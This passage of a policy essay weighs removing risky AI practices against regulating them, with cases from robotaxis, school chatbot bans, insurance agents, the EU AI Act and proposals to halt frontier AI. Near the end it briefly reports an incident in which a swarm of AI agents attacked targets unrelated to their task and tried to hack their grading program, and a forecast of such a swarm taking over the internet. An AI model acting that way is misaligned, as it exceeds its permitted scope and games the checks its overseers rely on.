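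It is hard to know whether a fix has worked when errors are this rare. If updated cars still entered one in every 1,000 closures they met, they would have a 61% chance of passing 500 closures without a mistake, and the fix would appear to have worked. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry. It could collect that record with specialists behind the wheel, as in the freeway tests Waymo has continued during the pause.

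Taking the cars off city streets as well would probably have led to more injuries. Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million driverless miles its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes. At that rate, we would expect roughly three more injury crashes for every million miles that people drove instead. The calculation is the company's own, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study that also found a large difference, over about 50 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that such comparisons are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing.

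We can't use the 82% figure to estimate how many people the freeway pause might hurt, because it comes from a comparison that excludes human drivers' freeway record. Some passengers will have switched to human drivers, and others will have taken longer Waymo trips on city streets, where cars meet more pedestrians. Either change could cause injuries that nobody will trace to the pause. Stopping only the freeway rides was still sensible, because it dealt with a known defect that could kill a road crew and kept the part of the service with the best evidence of safety.

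### School bans

School districts have tried a much broader removal. In September 2026, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that the two largest American districts had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

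New York tried this in January 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. It dropped the policy four months later, and the chancellor said the schools had reacted out of fear. A district also controls only part of its students' exposure to AI. It can block a chatbot at school, but students can use it at home, and software companies can add AI to programs the school already uses.

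It is uncertain whether the bans will help students learn. A Stanford review, which Education Week covered in November 2026, found only 52 studies among 1,686 papers that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

One experiment came close to testing a removal. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without AI, then tested them all without it. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than those who had no AI, but 17% worse in the test. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this drop in scores.

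That result supports removing answer-giving chatbots from homework more than it supports banning all chatbot use, but the narrower rule is harder to enforce because a teacher can't easily tell which kind of help a student had. A broad ban is a reasonable temporary measure if the district uses the time to find out what works, for example by letting randomly chosen schools try hint-giving tutors.

### Why waiting makes removal harder

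In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies this dilemma to AI, and the Carnegie Endowment's warning about utilities rests on the same concern.

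Waymo's freeway rides had been running for a year when California stopped them, and passengers still had other ways to travel. If the state had waited until companies had sold their vans and dismissed their drivers, a pause might have left shops without deliveries. Lost skills also make an AI system harder to remove, because an organisation may first have to train people to do the system's work.

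Collingridge recommended that people choose technologies that are easy to change if they turn out badly, rather than ban whatever they can't predict. Johnson and colleagues similarly advise owners of algorithms to limit what depends on them and budget for a backup. People can also remove things they have relied on for decades, but it takes longer. Countries began phasing lead out of petrol in the 1970s, and the last one to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021.

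A long period without accidents also makes it harder to remove a risky practice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the seals in its rockets. Each safe flight made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting the same way under pressure to release models. The three well-documented disasters they chose show how this drift happens but not how often it ends badly.

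### How competition blocks a removal

Suppose two firms each decide whether people should check their AI's work. The checks cost money but prevent accidents that would damage trust in the whole industry. The table gives each firm's profit, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checks** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A drops checks** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its checks, A earns 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A earns 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping them. A therefore gains by dropping its checks whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both end up with 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their checks. If only one firm then restores its checks, it falls from 8 to 6.

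If dropping the checks costs a firm more than 3, perhaps because customers leave or its insurer charges more, keeping them becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. If the cost is between 2 and 3, one firm will keep its checks, but the other still gains by dropping them.

The firms might also cooperate if they face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps its checks until the other drops them, and then drops its own permanently. A firm that drops first gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round. Keeping the checks is the better choice if, after each round, there is at least a 60% chance of another round. But each firm must be able to see what the other is doing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer reads what they approve. An AI company that expects the winner of the current race to stay ahead for good may also care little about later rounds.

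Real firms don't always face these payoffs. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank brought people back without waiting for their competitors, because poor service was hurting their own business. Competition is a bigger obstacle when most of the harm falls on other people, as it would if an AI company released a dangerous model.

### Steps for removing a practice

Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides 1,200 claims a day, and the insurer worries that the agent refuses valid ones. The insurer could carry out a removal as follows.

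1. **List the uses.** The insurer should check the agent's logs and ask staff what they rely on it for. It may find that the fraud team uses the agent's notes and the call centre reads its summaries to customers.
2. **Rehearse without the AI.** The insurer switches the agent off for a day and finds that its 12 experienced claims staff can decide 40 ordinary claims each, or 480 in total. It therefore can't remove the agent altogether. But only about 120 claims a day end in refusal, and if each of these takes longer, so that one person can handle ten a day, the 12 staff can decide them all. The insurer can remove the agent's power to refuse and let it go on approving the rest.
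3. **Set a test for success.** The insurer should do this before it changes anything, so that nobody can adjust the target afterwards. If the agent wrongly refuses 6% of the claims it turns down, the target for staff might be 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the insurer needs to recheck about 750 refusals by the agent and 750 by staff. It should also measure new harm, such as slower payments to people whose homes have flooded.
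4. **Restore skills.** Staff should practise on old claims whose correct outcome the insurer knows, without seeing the agent's answer. If they do no better than the agent, giving them the decision won't help customers.
5. **Withdraw in stages.** The insurer could start with a randomly chosen quarter of the claims, which gives staff about 30 refusals a day and reaches 750 in 25 working days. The remaining claims provide the comparison. If the agent is doing severe or permanent harm, the insurer should stop that use at once and accept a backlog, as California accepted longer taxi rides.
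6. **Watch for relapse.** The practice may return under another name, as PredPol did. Tired staff might paste claims into a chatbot, or a software update might switch automatic refusals back on. One named manager should have to approve any return, and the insurer should repeat the test every few months. It should also reopen the claims that the agent wrongly refused.

### Which practices are easiest to remove

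The table below rates the three fragilizing practices by how hard they are to remove. The ratings are judgements based on the cases so far, and the difficulty varies within each row. For example, a water company with a local monopoly can disconnect an agent without losing customers, but a trading firm that slows its software may lose business the same day. Cutting slack is probably the hardest practice to reverse, because managers have to keep paying for spare staff who seldom seem needed.

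| Practice | Who can act alone? | Cost of removing it | How easily can people reverse it later? | Competitive pressure to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking people out of decisions | Any organisation, for its own decisions | Low for a short list of irreversible actions, high for every action | Easily while experienced staff remain, slowly after they leave | Moderate in most firms, high among AI developers |
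| Connecting AI to systems where failures spread fast | An operator, for its own equipment, but not for a shared grid or market | Low for narrower permissions, high for full disconnection | Easily while manual controls and trained operators remain | Low for local monopolies, high in finance |
| Cutting slack | Any organisation that can afford the reserve | Moderate to high, and it recurs every year | Within hours for rented servers, over years for skilled staff | High in most industries |

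## How removal differs from restrictive regulation

Removing a practice differs from regulating it when the practice disappears and nobody has to keep watching for its return. If a government has to define the practice, inspect for it and fine people who continue, the removal is a form of regulation. Many real measures fall between the two. A halt to developing more capable AI, the most drastic removal anyone proposes, would need more policing than almost any existing rule.

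### The case that they are the same

Telling people to stop doing something is a prohibition. To stop water companies from letting AI agents set the chlorine dose, a government needs a law, inspectors and fines, as it would for any other safety rule. A company that wanted to use an agent for dosing is equally restricted whether officials call the policy a ban or a removal. Calling it a removal may even mislead voters, because it makes a disputed restriction sound routine.

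Competition strengthens this objection. A firm that gives up a profitable practice on its own may lose business to firms that keep it. The removals that matter most for catastrophic risk may therefore need a state to impose them on everyone. If via negativa works only when a state enforces it, it seems to add nothing to regulation.

Via negativa is a way of choosing what to change, while regulation is one way of getting people to change it. A company can remove a practice on its own, and some regulations only add safeguards. The two overlap when a state removes a practice by banning it.

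### What each approach requires

The table compares three ways of dealing with a water company's AI dosing.

| | The company gives it up | The state bans it | The state allows it under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The company | Lawmakers and inspectors | Lawmakers, inspectors, auditors and the company |
| Who has to prove something? | Nobody, since managers can act on a suspicion | The state, which has to justify the ban | The company, which has to show that it follows the rules |
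| What must people know in advance? | What relies on the agent, and how to dose without it | How to define AI dosing for every company | How dosing can go wrong, and which checks would catch it |
| What apparatus does it need? | Trained staff and a manual control | A definition, inspections and fines | Standards, records, audits, trained supervisors and fines |
| What is left? | No AI dosing at this company | No AI dosing wherever companies comply | AI dosing with somebody watching |

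A ban on AI dosing is more like the company's own decision to stop it than like supervision, because both aim to leave nothing to supervise. A supervisor can get tired or start approving everything. That can't happen if there is no AI dosing, but nobody gets its benefits either.

Taleb departs furthest from ordinary regulation on the burden of proof. He says that people who ask for evidence that they are harming the planet should be ignored, because they should be the ones producing evidence. By that rule, the agent's supplier would have to show that the agent's errors don't spread. Nobody can prove this for every possible error, so a strict version of the rule would forbid even an agent that only reads sensors. A more workable version would require more proof as exposure grows, so an agent that gives warnings would need little and one that doses a city's water would need a great deal.

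### Taleb on penalties and bans

Taleb thinks the state usually shouldn't remove harmful practices itself. In his letter, he calls himself a localist who fears the centralised state and blames bureaucrats for wars and disastrous farm policies. His general solution is "to move from regulation to penalties", so that people who endanger others have "skin in the game", meaning they share the losses they cause.

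Suppose a practice saves a company £1 million a year but has a 1% yearly chance of doing £200 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is £2 million a year. If the company has to pay for all the damage, it will do better by stopping, and no official needs to know that the practice exists.

The penalty fails if victims can trace the damage to the company in only one case out of four, because the company then expects to pay £500,000 a year and will keep the practice. It also fails if the company owns only £50 million. The company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is 1% of £50 million, which is again £500,000.

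Taleb makes an exception where harm is systemic and liability is hard to trace, especially for harm centuries ahead. He accepts that the state may have to ban practices that cause such harm, and he describes such a ban as via negativa. He thinks the state should handle only problems that nobody else can solve, and he complains that governments ban minor risks such as marijuana while encouraging systemic ones such as genetically modified crops.

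Penalties work well when an AI agent takes a shop's website offline, because the shop knows whose agent it was. They work much less well for a model that thousands of people have downloaded and altered, and not at all for a catastrophe after which no court remains to enforce them.

Taleb distrusts a state that lobbyists influence, yet he relies on that same state to decide which risks are systemic enough to ban. Penalties also need laws and courts, so they change the state's role more than they reduce it.

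### Haldane's case for simple rules

A simple ban can avoid some of the problems of regulation. The best-known case for simplicity is *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and Vasileios Madouros. It argues that complex financial regulation may be a poor way to control crises. Its example is a dog, which catches a frisbee by adjusting its speed to keep its angle of gaze constant, without solving equations of motion. NBR's *Regulators are fighting fires with fire* (2012) quotes Haldane's warning that "you do not fight complexity with complexity".

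Haldane's main example was bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A simple rule divides capital by the bank's total assets, so a bank with £4 of capital and £100 of assets has a ratio of 4%. Complex rules let banks count safer assets at less than full value. If the bank calculates that its £100 of assets should count as only £25, its ratio rises to 16% and it looks four times as safe with the same capital.

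Banks took advantage of this. The Bank of England's later speech *Turning the red tape tide* says that over 20 years the complex system halved the average capital banks assigned to their assets, and that the simple measure was ten times better at predicting which banks failed in the financial crisis. Kwak (2012) argues that simple rules are generally easier to monitor and harder to game, and notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American response to the crisis, had already generated more than 8,000 pages.

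In *The Dog and the Boomerang*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, Noss and Murphy (2017) reply that some risks move more like a boomerang, and that complex rules can catch these better. A simple capital rule requires the same capital for a government bond and a reckless loan, so a bank seeking a higher return has a reason to choose the loan.

An inspector can check the rule "no AI agent may make payments" by looking at the agent's permissions, while "AI agents may make payments with suitable safeguards" requires an auditor's judgement. But a bank could obey the simple rule by having an agent prepare every payment and a clerk approve 900 of them a day, too many to review carefully. Haldane's evidence also supports simple rules in general, and a simple rule, such as a minimum capital ratio, need not remove anything.

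### The EU's bans and its duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act both bans practices and imposes duties of supervision, so the two approaches can be compared within one law. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which covers AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

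Article 14 takes the other approach. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule them and stop them. Lawmakers have postponed this duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty itself hasn't changed.

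One reason for the delay is that supervision needs technical standards, which the bans did not. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready by October 2026. Lawmakers had always planned to start the bans 18 months before the rules for high-risk systems, but the further 16-month delay is good evidence that supervision takes more apparatus than a ban.

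The bans aren't simple either. The Commission needed more than 100 pages of guidance to explain them, and some have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack, usually with permission from a court or an independent authority, so these uses are supervised rather than removed.

None of the nine bans covers the practices that make systems fragile. A power company may still connect an AI agent to the grid. If the agent serves as a safety component, the Act will protect the company mainly through supervision, which lawmakers have postponed.

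### Nuclear decisions and the Manchester Compact

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons (Reuters, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. No country is known to let AI decide on a launch, so these commitments keep a practice from starting. That is much easier than ending one, because nobody has to retrain staff or give up equipment.

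The commitments don't provide for inspections, and they allow AI to analyse satellite images or recommend a response. A president who has ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning makes the final decision but depends on the system for the facts. A stronger removal would prevent anyone from ordering a launch based on an AI warning alone.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact also starts from human control, but it consists mostly of supervision. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to accept:

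- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails explicitly requires anyone to stop doing anything, though the first might in practice. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If governments enforced the first guardrail strictly, developers couldn't release a more capable model until someone found such a method, but under loose enforcement they could keep releasing models as long as they had a monitoring team. The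 British government has promised details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, and those details will matter more than the principle.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers can discourage a practice without banning it. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. The data company Verisk prepared standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover from January 2026.

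An exclusion removes the insurance and leaves the practice in place. Whether this gives companies the skin in the game that Taleb wants depends on the insurance it replaces. If an insurer had been covering the £200 million risk without charging for it, the company had no financial reason to stop the practice. After the exclusion, a company that owns £50 million expects to lose £500,000 a year, which is still less than the £1 million the practice saves it.

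A well-informed insurer could do more to remove the risk by continuing to cover it than by excluding it. The insurer would charge at least £2 million a year to cover this practice, so a company that had to be insured would give the practice up. An exclusion may also leave victims unpaid when the company goes bankrupt. Exclusions are therefore a useful sign that insurers can't estimate a risk, but a weak way of removing it.

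### Removals that restrict nobody

A government can sometimes make a system less fragile by stopping something it does itself. Such removals differ most clearly from restrictive regulation because nobody has to obey a new rule.

Ending a subsidy is one example of removal without restriction. Taleb cites American crop subsidies, which encouraged the spread of corn syrup, and argues that the state should protect people's safety instead of promoting things. More than 30 American states exempt data centres from sales tax. If those exemptions ended, companies would still be free to build but would pay more. The effect on fragility is uncertain, because a company that pays more for computing might save money by dismissing more staff.

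Ending a mandate to use AI is more precise. If a ministry has told every hospital to automate its appointments by a certain date, withdrawing the order lets hospitals keep their receptionists if they have good reason to. Employers can withdraw their own mandates too. In April 2025, the head of Shopify, a shopping software company, told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more staff. If a firm drops such a rule, its staff can still use AI, but managers can again ask for a spare engineer to help cover bad weeks.

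Legal shields protect companies from paying for some of the harm they cause. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would have given AI developers this protection when professionals such as doctors used their products, if the developers published certain information. Refusing or repealing a shield leaves companies exposed to the penalties that Taleb prefers. This approach works only for harm that victims can trace to its source, and companies may respond to lawsuits by adding warnings that few people read.

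These removals leave some people worse off, such as a company that planned its data centre around a tax exemption, but they are easier to carry out than bans because the government only has to change its own behaviour. They can't stop a practice that is profitable without government support, and most fragilizing practices are.

### When deregulators claim to subtract

People who want fewer rules can also say they are removing something harmful. On 23 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It directed officials to review what the government had done under Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked three days earlier, and to suspend or cancel whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results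 with the government.

Repealing a rule is a subtraction, and a rule can do iatrogenic harm like any other intervention. Whether the repeal makes a system safer depends on what the rule did under stress. If a government requires every bank to use the same AI model to detect fraud, a single blind spot could expose all the banks at once, so repealing the rule would make them less fragile. Repealing a duty to report safety tests would make the system more fragile if officials used the reports. Nobody would notice the difference in an ordinary year, but if a model had a dangerous flaw, hospitals and power companies would hear about it later than they would have with the reports. If officials never read the reports, the repeal would save money and do no harm.

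Biden's order was 15 months old and had no long record in its favour, but the AI systems it covered were just as new, so age doesn't settle whether to remove the rules. Anyone who doubts new rules because nobody can foresee their effects should doubt new AI systems for the same reason.

Other governments have also moved away from new rules. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the G20 members backed an American approach that favors existing regulators over new ones. China and Russia were among them, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). This approach avoids adding regulators, but it doesn't remove any AI practice.

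The EU's 2026 amendments combined both kinds of subtraction. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone duties for AI systems and to ban "nudifying" tools. The ban removes a harmful practice, while the postponement gives companies more time to meet the same duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the promised simplification more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and wanted a real reduction.

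### Halting the development of more capable AI

A halt to developing more capable AI would remove a hazard rather than reduce exposure to it. In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it.

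In 2026 people inside the laboratories joined in, though mostly to ask for less than a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down now, but that this didn't mean halting training or technical progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

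The main argument for a halt is that limits on exposure may not hold. Amodei says that in the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That forecast is speculative, but a halt wouldn't require predicting which barrier such a swarm would break. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, there is also no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe.

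A halt would leave today's models in use, including any with the faults that caused the incident. It would also delay benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The people those cures would have saved count as much as the people a halt would protect, and nobody can estimate well how many people are in either group.

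Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes an extra year or two would be valuable now. If he is right, the case for slowing down depends on how people use the time, and a halt during which nobody does safety research would only postpone the risk.

The most common objection is that rivals will catch up. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's, which follows from simple arithmetic. If the leaders are a year ahead and work at half speed, they lose six months of their lead every year, so their rivals catch up after two years. In that time the leaders have done one year's work, so they have delayed by one year. With a six-month lead, the delay would be only six months. A longer delay would require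 an agreement with China.

Such an agreement would need extensive enforcement. Inspectors would have to find out who owns large numbers of advanced chips and how the owners use them, in countries that don't trust one another. The July statement concedes that the technical and governance tools for this don't yet exist. Removing the hazard would therefore mean adding an international inspection system, which could itself fail in many ways.

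A halt in training could also end badly, because if chips keep improving during it, the first model trained afterwards might be far more capable than the last one before. Taleb's advice to split sources of harm into small pieces would favour small steps, with pauses for testing, over a long halt followed by a large jump in capability.

Critics doubt the motives of companies that ask for a slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid to have rules written in their favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A leading company does stand to gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. But the argument about exposure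 doesn't depend on who makes it, and Sacks's dare doesn't address the employees' reason for wanting coordination, which is that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

The government has so far let companies set their own pace. AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord isn't legally binding.

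*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements. Three of them, risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, are forms of supervision. The fourth, a limit on the overall pace, is a cap. The fifth, a speed limit that prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement, comes closest to a removal because it would stop companies from taking people out of AI research altogether. Amodei still calls a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable.

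The evidence that a halt might be needed is stronger than in 2023, but there is only weak evidence that anyone could enforce one. Developing the means to verify a halt is therefore a better first step than announcing one. Verification would also be useful for a short pause or a speed limit, and without it governments won't be able to stop even if they become convinced they should.

### Where the difference is real

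Negative wording alone doesn't make a rule a removal. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that AI systems respect rights not to be harmed, such as the right to life and the protection of property. They argue that such general limits would cover unforeseen situations better than many narrow rules. But an AI system would have to predict which of its plans violate a right and reject them, and adjudication would settle disputed cases. The AI system would still be able to do harm, so this is an added safeguard, whereas taking away its access to a dosing pump would be a removal.

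A practical test is to ask what would happen if inspections stopped. If the water company has disconnected the dosing pump from its network and its staff are used to setting it by hand, probably nothing would change for years. The same is true of a subsidy that a government has stopped paying, unless somebody votes to bring it back. In these cases removal does differ from regulation, and people can spend the effort of supervision on something else.

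A trading firm that slowed its software only because a regulator required it would probably speed it up again the day after the rule was lifted. A halt to training more capable AI would end almost as quickly, because every laboratory would expect its rivals to restart. In both cases, "removal" is just regulation, and anyone who proposes it should budget for inspectors, appeals and fines.
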